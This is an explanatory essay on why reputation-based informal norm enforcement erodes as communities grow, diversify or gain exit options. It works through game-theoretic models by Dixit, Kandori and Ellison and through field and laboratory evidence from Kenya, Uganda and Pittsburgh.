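# How informal norm enforcement erodes as communities grow and diversify

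## What holds an informal order together, and what does a newcomer change?

An informal norm is a shared rule of conduct that the members of a community uphold themselves, without the state. Many such norms rest on reputation. People follow them because they would lose future dealings if others learned of a breach. A trader, for example, pays his debts so that others will keep doing business with him. Scholars have described reputation-based orders among diamond dealers, ranchers and their neighbours, and the Maghribi traders, medieval merchants who worked through agents overseas. Most of these communities were small, and their members had a good deal in common. It is less clear what happens to such an order when the community grows, takes in people with other customs, or has members who could do just as well elsewhere.

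The question matters to an old argument about whether people need a government. In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes held that order requires a sovereign, because "covenants, without the sword, are but words". If a great multitude could keep justice with no common power over it, he argued, then all mankind could, and nobody would need a government at all. Informal orders are the usual counterexample. The economist Peter Leeson writes in *Anarchy Unbound* (2014) that "Hobbes was wrong", since people have secured property and cooperation without government and still do. The usual reply is that informal orders work only in small, close groups. Econlib (2007) reports with approval the economist Dani Rodrik's version, that non-coercive solutions to public-goods problems do not scale. Even Dixit (2009), in *Governance Institutions and Economic Activity*, an address largely about the merits of private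 arrangements, concludes that they can make contracts credible "only in the small group". Some people argue similarly about dangerous technology, including AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, contends that when innovation is rapid and many actors have diverse motives, the world stays exposed to catastrophe until it has far stronger policing and global governance. The newsletter essay *Lev-AI-athan* describes an "AI Leviathan", which would hold a monopoly on certain decisive capabilities so that nobody else could destroy the world.

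### How a reputation enforces a norm

Exchange is risky whenever one side has to act first. Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan*, in a passage Dixit quotes, that "he that performeth first, has no assurance the other will performe after". Often both sides are at risk. A Sicilian cattle rancher told the sociologist Diego Gambetta, in an account Dixit repeats, that the butcher knows the rancher wants to sell him a bad animal and the rancher knows the butcher wants to avoid paying, so they both pay a mafioso to make them agree. Economists call this kind of problem a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both were honest than if both cheated.

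Traders' own consciences can solve the problem, as can an outsider such as a court or a mafioso. When traders rely on reputation, they enforce good conduct themselves, mainly by choosing whom to deal with.

That punishment works only if the others learn that someone cheated and who it was. Dixit points out that if they don't know who cheated, they cannot target the punishment, and an untargeted one may not deter the particular person who is tempted.

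They also have to agree that it was a breach. Suppose a trader takes delivery of cloth and holds back a third of the price because some of it arrived damp. One neighbour might call this theft and another an ordinary deduction. Such disputes are common. Dixit counts it as cheating when someone keeps to the wording of a contract but ignores its spirit, and he cites work arguing that this is often a bigger problem than outright fraud. Writing in the *Chicago Journal of International Law*, Dixit lists only two components for any mechanism against cheating, detection and punishment. Agreement should be a third, between those two, because people can all see an act and still disagree about whether it was a breach.

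Then somebody has to withdraw something that the offender wants. This is harder than it looks, because a trader who refuses to deal with a cheat gives up a profitable deal too, and would rather leave the refusing to others. In theory the group can fix this by treating anyone who fails to punish as an offender in turn. In practice the fix is leaky. Princeton University's honour code obliges students to report cheating in examinations, and a student who stays silent violates the code as well. Yet in the surveys that Dixit cites, more than 60 percent of respondents said they would not turn in a friend. (That is what students say about friends, and they may be stricter with strangers.)

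How much an offender stands to lose depends on who joins in the punishment. Under bilateral punishment only the victim stops dealing with the offender, while under multilateral punishment others in the community stop as well. Leeson's chapter *Social Distance and Self-Enforcing Exchange* (2014) calls the bilateral kind a "one-man boycott". Some norms cannot rest on bilateral punishment. Dixit's example, taken from a Yogi Berra joke, is the custom of going to other people's funerals, where the person being honoured can never return the favour. In trade, people change partners, and a given pair may not meet often enough for the loss of the victim's business to matter. Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) works out the theory for that situation, in which defection against one person brings sanctions from others.

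### When honesty pays

Simple arithmetic shows how much difference the others make. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a trader puts on the next period compared with this one. If d is 0.9, a coin due next period is worth 0.9 of a coin today, a coin due the period after that is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and so on. Patient traders have a high d, but even a patient trader has a low d if they expect the dealings to end soon.

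Now suppose that cheating brings a one-time gain g, and that from the next period onwards it costs the trader an amount v in every period, for good. The value today of that stream of losses is v × (d + d² + d³ + …), and the sum in the brackets equals d/(1 − d). So honesty pays when

g ≤ d/(1 − d) × v.

The gain from cheating must be at most d/(1 − d) times the value lost per period. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky 2022), a survey of the game theory, gives the same condition for players who cooperate until somebody defects and then never cooperate again. In that survey, v is what a player earns while cooperation lasts minus what the player earns after it has broken down.

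A trader with d = 0.9, for example, has d/(1 − d) = 9. Every period, the trader makes one trade worth 1 with each of five regular partners. Then one partner hands over a large consignment on credit, which the trader could keep for a gain of 30.

If the victim alone would stop dealing with the trader, the trader loses 1 per period. That loss is worth 9 today, less than the 30 gained by cheating, so the trader cheats. If all five partners would stop, the same trader loses 5 per period, which is worth 45 today, more than the 30, and so pays the debt.

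Dixit compares the condition to an "efficiency wage", a wage high enough that an employee would not risk losing the job. Honest dealing must earn the trader more each period than the gain from cheating would yield as an investment. For a gain of 30 and a d of 0.9, that yield is 30/9, or about 3.33 a period. Five partners bring in 5 and four bring in 4, both of which are enough, but three bring in too little. This small order can therefore lose only one of the five partners and still hold.

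How much enforcement a community needs depends partly on how patient its members are. *Social Distance and Self-Enforcing Exchange* imagines a society of very patient people and one of very impatient people, and notes that among the patient, a boycott by one person may be enough to deter cheating. In the example, that would take a d of about 0.97, at which losing a single partner outweighs the 30 gained by cheating. Below about 0.86, even a boycott by all five fails. Between those two figures, the trader's honesty depends on people who were not party to the deal, so the community's size and make-up matter most in this range.

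The condition generously assumes that the boycott is certain, immediate and permanent. It also describes an exchange norm, one whose breach mainly harms a trading partner, as an unpaid debt does. A market can survive a few unpaid debts. A restraint norm forbids actions that put everyone at risk, and a single breach can defeat it. The condition would then have to hold for every member, because a boycott that begins after the damage comes too late to prevent it. Bostrom's argument is about dangers of that sort, so an order that works well enough among merchants would not by itself answer it.

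### Growth, different expectations and somewhere else to go

People who say that informal orders fail when they grow often mean several things at once. The community may have more members, its members may expect different things of one another, or they may have an exit option, meaning something they can earn outside the community after it excludes them. Each of these weakens the threat by shrinking v, the value lost per period, but in a different way.

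The size of the community does not appear in the condition. If the trader still makes five trades a period, and every partner hears of every breach, the loss is worth 45 in a town of fifty and in a city of fifty thousand. Wolitzky argues more generally that when everyone observes everything, the patience that cooperation requires does not depend on group size, and there is "no obvious reason" why larger groups should find it harder. Growth may even help, since a bigger market can bring the trader more business and so more to lose. But Wolitzky calls the assumption that everyone observes everything strong for a small group and even more extreme for a large one. Growth therefore changes the share of the trader's partners who learn of the breach. If two of the five never hear of it and carry on trading, the loss drops to 3 a period, which is worth 27, and the trader keeps the consignment.

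Different expectations weaken enforcement even after everyone has heard about a cheat. In *Social Distance and Self-Enforcing Exchange*, a working paper that preceded the chapter of the same name, Leeson separates this problem from that of size. Large numbers make it impractical to tell everyone about a cheat. Social distance, his term for how little people share in such things as language, religion and custom, makes it harder for them to agree on what counts as cheating and how to punish it. Suppose all five partners hear about the consignment, but two come from a place where keeping it would be a fair reply to an earlier slight. Those two go on trading, and the threat is again worth 27, this time because a smaller share of the informed partners treats the act as a breach.

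These two problems overlap somewhat. Leeson notes that social distance also makes communication harder, so it affects who hears as well as who agrees. Group size may also affect agreement. Wolitzky's result assumes that the players have already settled on one way of cooperating. He mentions that settling on one may be harder in a larger group, but he knows of no work on repeated games that tests this. Hobbes worried more about differing judgements than about the spread of news. The members of his multitude fail because they are "distracted in opinions" about how best to use their strength, and so they hinder one another.

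Leeson accepts that multilateral punishment breaks down among large numbers of diverse people, but he disputes that only a state can then make trade safe. He argues that strangers can instead screen one another before they deal. The small-group answer to Hobbes's critics therefore makes two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that boycotts weaken as a community grows and diversifies, and the second is that only a government can replace them.

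An exit option can weaken enforcement even when everyone hears about the cheating and agrees that it was wrong. Suppose all five partners would hear, be outraged and stop trading with the cheat, but the trader has a cousin in another port who offers business worth 2 a period. The real loss is then 5 − 2 = 3 a period, which is again worth 27, too little to deter cheating. Any outside income above about 1.67 would have the same effect. An exit option can also exist within the same market. On an online marketplace, Wolitzky notes, a seller with a ruined record can usually quit and come back under a new name, so no punishment can leave an established member worse off than a newcomer.

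The three cases come to the same figure because the example is set up that way, but in a real community, too, somebody who saw only that debts were going unpaid could not tell which of the three had happened. The right remedy depends on which it was. A better register of bad debts would help the partners who never heard about a default, but it would do nothing about the cousin in the other port.

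An entrant, meaning a person, firm or group that joins an activity after its norms have formed, can bring all of these changes at once. A foreign merchant house that sets up in the trader's town is one more party to keep informed, may have its own idea of what a promise covers, and has a home market to fall back on. It can also weaken the hold on existing members, because a house that will deal with anybody gives them somewhere to go after a boycott. Changes that are harmless separately can be enough together to make the threat of a boycott fail. If one of the five partners fails to hear of the breach, the threat is still worth 36 and the trader stays honest. The threat is also worth 36 if all five hear but the new house offers business worth 1 a period. If both happen, it falls to 27, which is too little to keep the trader honest.

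## Why is cheating harder to punish in a larger group?

The trader with the consignment would gain 30 by cheating and lose 45 if all five partners stopped trading with them. If news travels badly and a cheat loses only a share q of that trade, honesty pays when 45q is at least 30, so q must be at least two thirds.

Slow news also weakens the threat of a boycott. If all five hear about the cheating but start their boycott k periods late, the threat is worth 45 × 0.9^k. After a delay of three periods it is worth 32.8, which still deters cheating, but after four it is worth 29.5, which does not.

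Whether q falls as a community grows depends on who knows whom. Suppose a future partner hears the victim's story only if the two have an acquaintance in common. Dixit (2007), in *Economic Governance 2*, a set of lecture slides, gives the chance of that. If any two members know each other with probability p, then each of the other n − 2 members knows both the victim and the partner with probability p², and the chance that at least one of them does is

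1 − (1 − p²)^(n−2).

If everyone knows ten others, the chance that two members share an acquaintance is 87 percent in a community of 50, 18 percent in one of 500 and 2 percent in one of 5,000. If the trader's partners are drawn at random from the community, the threat stops working at a little over ninety members. Growth would help if any two members remained as likely to know each other, since there would be more possible go-betweens, but each person in the community of 5,000 would then have to know about a thousand others. To keep the chance of a shared acquaintance steady, the number of people each member knows has to grow with the square root of the community's size, so members of a community a hundred times larger need ten times as many acquaintances. This calculation probably exaggerates how fast gossip fails as a community grows, because news can pass through more than one go-between,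 and Dixit notes that real networks often combine tight local clusters with short chains between any two members.

### Honest neighbours and dishonest strangers

Most people trade mainly with those nearby, who hear the same gossip, rather than with random members of the community. Dixit (2003) built a model around this in *Trade Expansion and Contract Enforcement*.

The traders stand along a circle of circumference 2L, so the farthest anyone can be from anyone else is L. Distance on the circle can be social or economic as well as geographic. There are two periods, and in each of them chance pairs the traders off. In the first period a pair plays a prisoner's dilemma. If one cheats, the victim spreads the word, and a second-period partner who has heard it will not deal with the cheat. Two traders hardly ever meet twice, so victims cannot punish anyone by themselves. Dixit uses three formulas,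 in which e is the usual base of natural logarithms, about 2.718:

- The chance of meeting someone at distance x is proportional to e^(−αx), so it shrinks with distance.
- The chance that the news reaches someone at distance y from the victim is e^(−βy), which also shrinks.
- The possible gain from trading with someone at distance x is proportional to e^(θx), which grows.

The larger α, β and θ are, the more distance affects meetings, news and gains, respectively. Dixit assumes that α is greater than θ, so meetings become rarer with distance faster than they become more valuable.

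A trader considering cheating weighs the immediate gain against a loss spread over everyone they might meet next. Each possible partner adds to that loss the chance of meeting them, times the chance that they have heard about the cheating, times the value of the deal they would refuse. Dixit's full version sums these losses with a complicated integral around the circle, but a simplified version can use the numbers from the worked example, with α = 2 and β = θ = 1. The gain from cheating stays at 30, whoever the victim is, and the loss is scaled to equal 45 in a tiny world where everybody is a next-door neighbour and hears everything.

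On a very large circle, the loss from cheating someone at distance x then works out at 45 × (1 + x) × e^(−x). That is 45 for a next-door neighbour, about 33 for someone at distance 1 and about 18 for someone at distance 2. It passes 30 at a distance of 1.19. The trader is honest with anyone closer than that and cheats anyone farther away. The people around a distant victim will certainly hear the story, but the trader seldom meets them, and the people whom the trader meets every day live too far from the victim to hear it. (If distant deals also offer more to steal, as seems likely, honesty stops even closer to home.)

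In a small enough world, traders are all close enough to each other that everyone can be honest with everyone. With these numbers, this is possible as long as the farthest trader is no more than 1.62 away.

Surprisingly, the reach of honesty in the model shrinks just past that size. It falls from 1.62 to 1.27 when the farthest trader is at distance 2, so people who could trust each other in the smaller world no longer can.

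Dixit (2009) explains this with two circles. The first is exactly the critical size, and a trader O is just undecided about cheating P, who stands directly opposite. P's neighbours on either side are close together, so if O cheats one of them, the other is almost sure to hear. The second circle is slightly larger, with people added at the far end. Two traders, P1 and P2, are each as far from O as P was, but the newcomers stand between them. If O cheats P1, the news may not reach P2. O therefore has less to lose by cheating than before, and now cheats. By the same reasoning, O will also cheat people slightly closer than P1.

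The newcomers also have an opposite effect, because they are potential partners, and valuable since they are far away, so O has more business to lose. In the slides, Dixit says that the reach of honesty shrinks unless β is small relative to θ, meaning that news carries well compared with how fast trade gains value with distance. In numerical calculations with plausible values, it shrank. The result is therefore a tendency, and the paper's abstract describes honesty only as "likely to decrease".

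### When is it worth paying for a court?

The model also puts a value on honest trade, which makes it possible to compare an informal order with a costly formal one. If traders are honest up to a distance X in a world where the farthest trader is at L, the benefit per trader is

V(X, L) = α/(α − θ) × (1 − e^(−(α−θ)X)) / (1 − e^(−αL)).

This is the average gain from a deal, counting only deals between people close enough to be honest with each other. An outside enforcer, such as a court backed by police, could make everyone honest at any distance, for a cost c per unit of the circle. The benefit would then be V(L, L) − c. The table continues the same example with c = 0.4, where 1 is the value of an honest deal with a next-door neighbour.

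| Distance to the farthest trader | How far honesty reaches without a court | Benefit without a court | Benefit with a court, after its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | everyone | 1.46 | 1.06 |
| 1.62 | everyone | 1.67 | 1.27 |
| 2 | 1.27 | 1.47 | 1.36 |
| 2.35 | 1.22 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| 3 | 1.20 | 1.40 | 1.51 |
| very large | 1.19 | 1.39 | 1.60 |

Up to a size of 1.62, a court would be a waste because everyone is already honest. Between 1.62 and 2.35, the informal order is failing, but a court would still cost more than it brought in. Past 2.35, the court is worth its cost. Communities of around 2.35 do worst, and Dixit writes in his abstract that, in general, "Intermediate-size worlds fare worst." In this example, even a very large world with a court reaches only 1.60, below the 1.67 of the largest community that could do without one. In his slides, Dixit jokingly calls this possibility an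 "anti-globalization theorem". The result depends on the court's cost, and a court at 0.2 would close the gap.

A growing community could therefore get poorer for a while even if everyone in it behaved sensibly, and even if a court would eventually make it richer than before. One weakness Dixit lists is that the model compares communities of different sizes, each in a settled state, and leaves out how people would move from one arrangement to the other. Members of a community of size 2.5 might know they needed a court and still fail to agree on paying for one. They might also find something between gossip and a court, like the monitors who pass news between small markets in Dixit's *Two-Tier Market Institutions*.

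The economist Shuhe Li reached a similar conclusion with a simpler argument, which Dixit summarises. A formal system has high fixed costs because somebody has to pass laws, set up courts and pay a police force, but each additional deal between strangers then costs little. A system based on relationships costs almost nothing to start, because people begin with friends and neighbours, but expanding it becomes more and more expensive as they have to get to know less familiar people. Formal rules therefore become cheaper than relationships when the volume of trade is large. In the circle, one reason the cost of relationships rises is that news fades with distance.

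Trade statistics fit this picture reasonably well. Espinoza and Morales-Arilla (2026) studied exports of specialised goods, which leave both sides exposed because the seller has to adapt them to a particular buyer. They found that the quality of a country's contract enforcement matters mainly at longer distances. Nearby buyers and sellers can visit each other instead of relying on courts. Business travel and passenger flights also fall more steeply with distance when the destination has weak enforcement. This is evidence that proximity can substitute for courts, but the mechanism is two firms monitoring each other, which need not involve gossip among many traders.

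Adding a court may also weaken informal enforcement, an effect the circle model leaves out. Masten and Prufer (2014) model courts and communities as suited to different kinds of transaction, and conclude that having courts reduces what a community can enforce by itself. Dixit gives one reason in another of the lecture's models, which is that a cheat who has lost everybody's trust can still do business under contracts that a court will enforce. Better courts therefore make a bad reputation less of a threat, and a partly developed legal system could be worse than none.

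### Can strangers punish a cheat they cannot identify?

The enforcement described so far works only if the punishers know who cheated. A second kind doesn't require this, so in principle it should suit the large communities where gossip fails. Acemoglu and Wolitzky make this distinction in *Sustaining Cooperation*, where small groups can exclude an offender and large ones can rely on what game theorists call contagion.

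Kandori showed in 1992 that a community can sustain cooperation even if its members know only their own experience. Pei (2023) explains how in *Lecture 16*. In every round, each player plays a prisoner's dilemma with a randomly chosen partner. Players don't know who their partner is, and they never learn what happened in other pairs. Everyone cooperates until they see a defection, then defects against everybody from then on.

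Under this rule, a cheat gains once, but cooperation in the community then slowly breaks down. The victim defects in the next round against someone who had nothing to do with the cheating, that person defects in the round after, and the defections eventually reach the cheat. If players care enough about the future, fear of this keeps everyone honest.

Cheating is harder to punish in a larger group because distrust takes longer to spread. The number of defectors can at most double each round, so distrust needs at least four rounds to take over a group of 14 and at least ten in a group of 1,000. Meanwhile, the cheat keeps meeting people who still cooperate. *A Tractable Analysis of Contagious Equilibria* (Camera and Gioffré, 2014) gives an exact condition for when staying honest is worthwhile. It uses the share of a cheat's future meetings in which the other player still cooperates, with earlier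 meetings weighted more heavily. That share must be no more than 1/(1 + γ), where γ is the one-time gain from cheating divided by what a player earns each round from mutual cooperation over mutual defection. If those two amounts are equal, γ is 1 and the share can be at most half. Camera and Gioffré calculate that players need more patience to stay honest as the temptation to cheat or the number of players increases.

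A second, less obvious difficulty is that victims must want to pass the distrust on. When a player is cheated in the first round, probably only one other person has started cheating. By continuing to cooperate, the victim might slow the collapse and get several more rounds of good business. If victims reason this way, the threat that distrust will spread is empty.

Kandori assumed that cooperating with a defector hurts so much that nobody will risk it. Camera and Gioffré calculate that a loss of N − 2 times the benefit from cooperation, where N is the number of players, is enough however patient the players are. That is 12 times the benefit for a group of 14 and 998 times for a group of 1,000. A smaller loss can be enough at a particular level of patience, but Pei still describes the loss that the theorem needs as implausibly large when the group is large. Patience makes this problem worse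 because patient players, though more afraid of starting a collapse in cooperation, are also more reluctant to spread one.

Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, found a way around this by making the punishment milder. Suppose that all the players see the same random number after each round, and that a high number means a general amnesty, after which everyone cooperates again. The chance of an amnesty reduces how much a player expects to lose by spreading distrust. That chance can be set so that a player is only just willing to stay honest while everyone else is. Once others have started defecting, the same player is willing to defect too, because many of the people this would turn into defectors are going to defect anyway. If honesty needs a d of at least 0.8, for instance, and the players' d is 0.9, the punishment should continue after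 each round with probability 0.8/0.9, or about 89 percent.

Ellison also showed that very patient players can sustain cooperation without the random number. They can split the game into several separate ones, as if a breach at a Monday market counted only at later Monday markets. The next Monday is further off than the next day, so players give it less weight, and the punishment becomes milder without any amnesty. With either method, cooperation is possible for any temptation, any loss and any fixed group size, as long as d is close enough to 1, though how close depends on the size of the group.

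Even so, contagion is a dangerous way to keep order, because in Kandori's version a single defection, by accident or out of spite, ends cooperation for the whole community. Amnesties repair this if mistakes are rare and independent of one another. They are less useful against a player who always defects, because people have to believe that others will cooperate after the amnesty. Pei points out that they may doubt this if their own experience suggests that the community contains many such players. A larger group is also more likely to have at least one. If one person in a hundred always defects, a group of 14 has a 13 percent chance of including such a person, and a group of 500 is nearly certain to. *Noise Tolerant Community Enforcement* notes that Kandori and Dixit both leave errors and false reports out of their models. It finds that when these are included, communities are efficient mainly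 for relationships with low stakes.

Much real trade does not fit the contagion model. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player who spreads distrust by defecting gains something at once, but a customer who has bought bad cloth gains nothing by refusing to trust the next seller. Deb and González-Díaz (2019), in *Enforcing social norms*, prove that anonymous buyers and sellers can still cooperate if they begin with a long phase in which one side builds trust by resisting the temptation to cheat. Oddly, the proof requires a community large enough that no buyer thinks their own reaction will decide whether distrust spreads. It also requires very patient players who all follow a fairly elaborate schedule.

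### What people do in the laboratory

These theorems show that strangers could cooperate. In *Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction*, Duffy and Ochs (2008) tested whether they would. They ran 28 sessions with 344 undergraduates in Pittsburgh. In each round, two players earned 20 cents each if both cooperated and 10 cents each if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 30 cents and the other got nothing. After every round there was a 90 percent chance of another, which gives the future the same weight as a d of 0.9. In some sessions the computer kept pairs together for a whole game, and in others it drew new, anonymous pairs after each round. Duffy and Ochs checked that, with these payoffs, contagion could in theory sustain full cooperation in groups of up to 30.

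Most of the sessions had 14 players. Cooperation was similar in the first round, at 48 percent in fixed pairs and 43 percent among strangers. In fixed pairs it rose from an average of 46 percent in the first half of a session to 63 percent in the second, while among strangers it fell from about 10 percent to under 5 percent. When Duffy and Ochs switched a group from fixed pairs to random ones partway through, cooperation collapsed at once, and when they switched a group the other way, it recovered. The same people behaved differently under each kind of pairing, so the failure to cooperate among strangers had little to do with their characters.

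Three further sessions help to explain this. Before playing, each subject said how many of the other 13 would have to cooperate before they would too. Between half and four fifths of each group gave a number, with a median of eight, and the rest said they would never cooperate. Only about a quarter of the players, or three or four people out of 13, cooperated in the opening game, which was too few for most of the students who were willing to cooperate if enough others did.

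Duffy and Ochs also tried groups of six. Distrust gets back to its source much faster among six people than among 14, so contagion should have been a stronger threat. But the smaller size made no significant difference, either for strangers or for fixed pairs. This doesn't show that size is unimportant.

Each kind of matching had only three sessions with groups of six, too few to detect a moderate effect. Strangers also cooperated so little in groups of 14 that a larger group could hardly have done worse. The result is stronger evidence against contagion, which failed even in the small groups where it should have worked best.

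Cooperation among the strangers stayed below 20 percent even when they had a little information about their partners. In some sessions players saw what their new partner had done in the previous round, and in others they saw the average payoff from the partner's last game. These results need not contradict Kandori's second theorem, which says that a community can reach any mutually beneficial outcome if its members carry labels, such as a reputation or a licence, that it updates systematically. One past move is a poor label because a player who defected last time may have been cheating or punishing a cheat, and the next partner cannot tell which.

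Other experiments have found more cooperation among strangers. Camera and Casari (2009), in *Cooperation among Strangers under the Shadow of the Future*, used groups of only four and a 95 percent chance of another round, so their subjects had more reason to care about the future. They found that cooperation can survive among anonymous players, and that some forms of monitoring and punishment raise it significantly. Their subjects mostly preferred to punish selectively, whereas contagion punishes whoever comes next.

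*Money and Trust among Strangers* (Camera, Casari and Bigoni, 2013) found that people cooperated less in large groups than in small ones, even though the payoffs from cooperating and what players could observe were the same in both. In the experiment, subjects had repeated chances to help an anonymous partner, who kept changing. When they could also give worthless tokens in return for help, cooperation did not fall in larger groups. A token gives a stranger some evidence that its holder has helped others, even if the stranger doesn't know the holder's history.

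All of these groups are tiny next to a town or an industry, and the stakes were small. Subjects in the Pittsburgh sessions with 14 players took home an average of $18.64 from fixed pairs and $14.86 from random ones, so the breakdown of cooperation cost them less than four dollars on average. They could not choose their partners, ask around about them or refuse to deal, which are the main ways traders protect themselves. Random matching therefore probably understates how well strangers can keep order. But the laboratory also made order easier to keep. The players were students at one university, and cheating meant pressing Y instead of X, so nobody had to argue about whether a breach had taken place.

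## Does cultural distance between members weaken enforcement?

Cultural distance can keep people out of a boycott even after they have heard about the cheating. The trader has reason to stay honest only if at least two thirds of the trader's business is with people who join, the same threshold as for the share who hear the news. Suppose 80 percent of the partners hear about the cheating and 80 percent of those join the boycott. Either share would be high enough alone, but multiplied together they come to 64 percent, so the threat is worth 28.8, less than the 30 gained by cheating.

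Differences of language, religion and custom could weaken enforcement in four ways:

- Members may disagree about what counts as a breach. If a borrower repays a loan without interest, a lender who thinks interest sinful will see an honest man, and another lender will see a cheat.
- Gossip may stop at the edge of a group, because people talk mostly with those who share their language or place of worship.
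- A group's sanctions may not reach outsiders. A member who cheats can lose standing, or a good marriage for a child, as well as trade. If that is worth 1 a period, a member stays honest even when only three of the five partners join the boycott, because a loss of 4 a period is worth 36. An outsider never had the standing, so loses only 3, worth 27, and cheats.
- Members may care less about outsiders. They may feel less guilt about cheating them, and less anger when somebody else does.

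If people boycott only those who cheat their own group, a trader's honesty also depends on who the victim is. Suppose a trader does 70 percent of their business with a majority group and 30 percent with a minority. Cheating a majority member then costs the trader 31.5, while cheating a minority member costs 13.5, so the trader cheats only the minority. If the split is 60 to 40, neither group's boycott would cost the trader 30, so the trader cheats both.

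### Schools and wells in western Kenya

The best-known field evidence concerns neighbours paying for things they share. In *Ethnic Diversity, Social Sanctions, and Public Goods in Kenya*, Miguel and Gugerty (2004) studied primary schools and wells in Busia and Teso, two poor rural districts. About two thirds of the residents were Luhya, a quarter were Teso and most of the rest were Luo. The government paid the teachers, but parents paid for desks, chalk and classrooms through annual fees and village fundraisers called harambees, where people give money in front of a cheering crowd. Ten of the twelve headmasters interviewed said they regularly read out the names of late payers at school meetings, and one said that parents who had paid "bully those who have not paid".

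Miguel and Gugerty's model assumes that social pressure to contribute works perfectly within an ethnic group and not at all between groups. Suppose all households want the same school, which is worth 1.5 to each of them if everyone contributes and proportionately less if fewer do, and that contributing costs a household 0.9. If everyone belongs to one group, they all pay and each comes out 0.6 ahead. If a minority makes up 30 percent of the village, the majority still pays, because its own contributions give each household 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05, which is more than the 0.9 cost. The minority doesn't pay, because its contributions would add only 0.45 per household. If the majority falls below 60 percent, it stops paying too, and the school gets nothing.

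Testing this is difficult because diverse places may differ in other ways, and a good school may attract children from several groups. Miguel and Gugerty therefore measured diversity in the surrounding area rather than among the school's pupils. Wars and migrations had largely settled who lived where by the end of the nineteenth century, and colonial rule then fixed the boundaries. Few people have moved since. In another survey, only three of 507 households reported buying or selling land in 1997 or 1998. Diverse areas also resembled uniform ones on most measures of wealth, parents' education and teacher quality.

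The 84 schools with complete records fitted the model fairly well. Areas of average diversity raised about 20 percent less money per pupil than completely homogeneous areas. Most of the gap came from harambees, where neighbours can see who gives, and school fees did not differ significantly. School committees in areas of average diversity also recorded 31 percent fewer threats against parents who had not contributed. They recorded routine business about as often, so careless minute-taking probably doesn't explain the difference. Among 667 wells built with Finnish aid, those in areas of average diversity were 6 percentage points less likely to work. Miguel and Gugerty do not consider the well results definitive on their own, and they had no data on sanctions there.

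The figure for threats matters most here, but it has other possible explanations. A committee that plans fewer fundraisers has less reason to threaten anyone, and parents who care little about the school may both give less and threaten less, as Miguel and Gugerty acknowledge. The minutes seldom record whom the committee threatened, so they can't establish whether minority parents escaped the pressure. The funding result is also somewhat fragile. With one of the two measures of local diversity, it is no longer statistically significant when the analysis compares only schools in the same administrative division.

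### Which of the four is it?

The Kenyan data cannot show why people would pressure only members of their own group. In *Why Does Ethnic Diversity Undermine Public Goods Provision?*, Habyarimana, Humphreys and colleagues (2007) investigated this with a series of games in Kampala, Uganda. They recruited 300 people at random from a poor, ethnically mixed part of the city to play for real money with partners from their own ethnic group and from others.

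They found no sign that people cared less about outsiders. In one game, each subject shared ten coins, worth about a day's income in total, with two other people. Subjects could see pictures of these two people, who could not see them. They gave away almost half the money, and gave no more to members of their own group than to anyone else. In a survey, the groups also had much the same priorities for drainage, rubbish collection and security.

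When recipients could see who was dividing the coins, the more selfish subjects, about 40 percent of the total, gave their own group between 23 and 52 shillings more, out of 1,000, than they gave others. Subjects of this type had shown no favouritism when they were anonymous. Habyarimana and colleagues infer that they expected to answer for selfishness more to their own group than to other groups.

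Another game tested whether a group can reach its own members more easily. The researchers gave 148 subjects the name, photograph and parish of a stranger, and offered up to 20,000 shillings, more than half a month's average income, for finding that person within a day. Subjects succeeded 43 percent of the time when the stranger was from their own ethnic group and 28 percent of the time otherwise. People who are easier to find are presumably easier to gossip about and to punish. (With so few searches, a gap of this size could still be luck, and it is significant only at the 10 percent level.)

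Finally, subjects played a prisoner's dilemma, in some rounds with a third player who could pay 500 shillings to wipe out a defector's earnings. Among the less selfish subjects, who did most of the punishing, 58 percent punished a defector when all three players came from the same group, compared with 35 percent when the players came from different groups. Everyone had the same power to punish, but people were more willing to use it within their own group. If the trader's partners behaved like this, a boycott would be worth 26 in a uniform community and 16 in a mixed one, and neither would be enough to protect the consignment. But these subjects were paying about half a day's income to punish one stranger for cheating another, so the difference between the two rates is more informative than the rates themselves.

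One result went against what the researchers expected. Without the third player, subjects were 18 percentage points more likely to cooperate with their own group than with the other group. With the third player present, that difference disappeared, and overall cooperation rose from 56 to 62 percent. So a visible enforcer seems to have encouraged cooperation between strangers, much as a shared background did within groups. This is encouraging for mixed communities, because they can appoint an enforcer even though their members lack a common ancestry.

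The results of the Kampala games therefore suggest that people cooperate more within their own group because members can reach one another and are ready to punish, rather than because of fellow feeling. The games did not test disagreement about what counts as a breach, since defection in a game is unambiguous. In practice, people who both want better drains may still disagree about whether a late payment is cheating. Habyarimana and colleagues also accept that subjects may have expected their own group to cooperate without thinking about punishment.

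Diversity does not have these effects everywhere. Glennerster, Miguel and Rothenberg, in *Collective Action in Diverse Sierra Leone Communities*, used 1963 census data to account for people choosing where to live, and found that diverse communities did not have worse local public goods. Miguel worked on both this study and the Kenyan one, so the results probably don't differ because they came from rival camps of researchers. In a Tanzanian district close to the Kenyan ones, where the government had long promoted a common national identity, the gap in school desks between diverse and uniform areas was near zero. Ethnic difference alone therefore doesn't determine whether neighbours can enforce a norm. Some of the apparent effect of diversity may also be due to inequality, which Miguel and Gugerty lacked the data to examine.

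### Groups that police their own members

The political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin argued in *Explaining Interethnic Cooperation* (1996) that a mixed society can limit cheating between groups even if people punish mainly within their own group. They pointed out that neighbouring ethnic groups mostly live in peace, even where the state is weak, and offered two explanations. Both assume that people know the members of their own group as individuals but can tell only which group an outsider belongs to.

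One explanation is fear of retaliation. If a member of one group cheats a member of another, the victim's whole group stops cooperating with the offender's whole group. In the worked example, suppose the trader and 99 neighbours each trade with one partner in a foreign town, and each partnership is worth 1 a period. If the trader cheats the foreign partner, the town stops dealing with all 100. The trader gains 30 and loses only 9, but the 100 together lose 900.

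The neighbours therefore have a strong reason to stop the trader themselves, which is Fearon and Laitin's other explanation. If the trader's four partners at home refuse to deal with anyone who cheats a foreigner, a trader who cheats would lose 4 a period at home, worth 36, so the trader pays the debt. The foreigners only need to leave the punishment to the trader's own group and believe that it will follow, even if they don't know who the trader is or what the trader has done before. Some medieval towns had a similar legal rule, which held a whole community liable for a member's debts.

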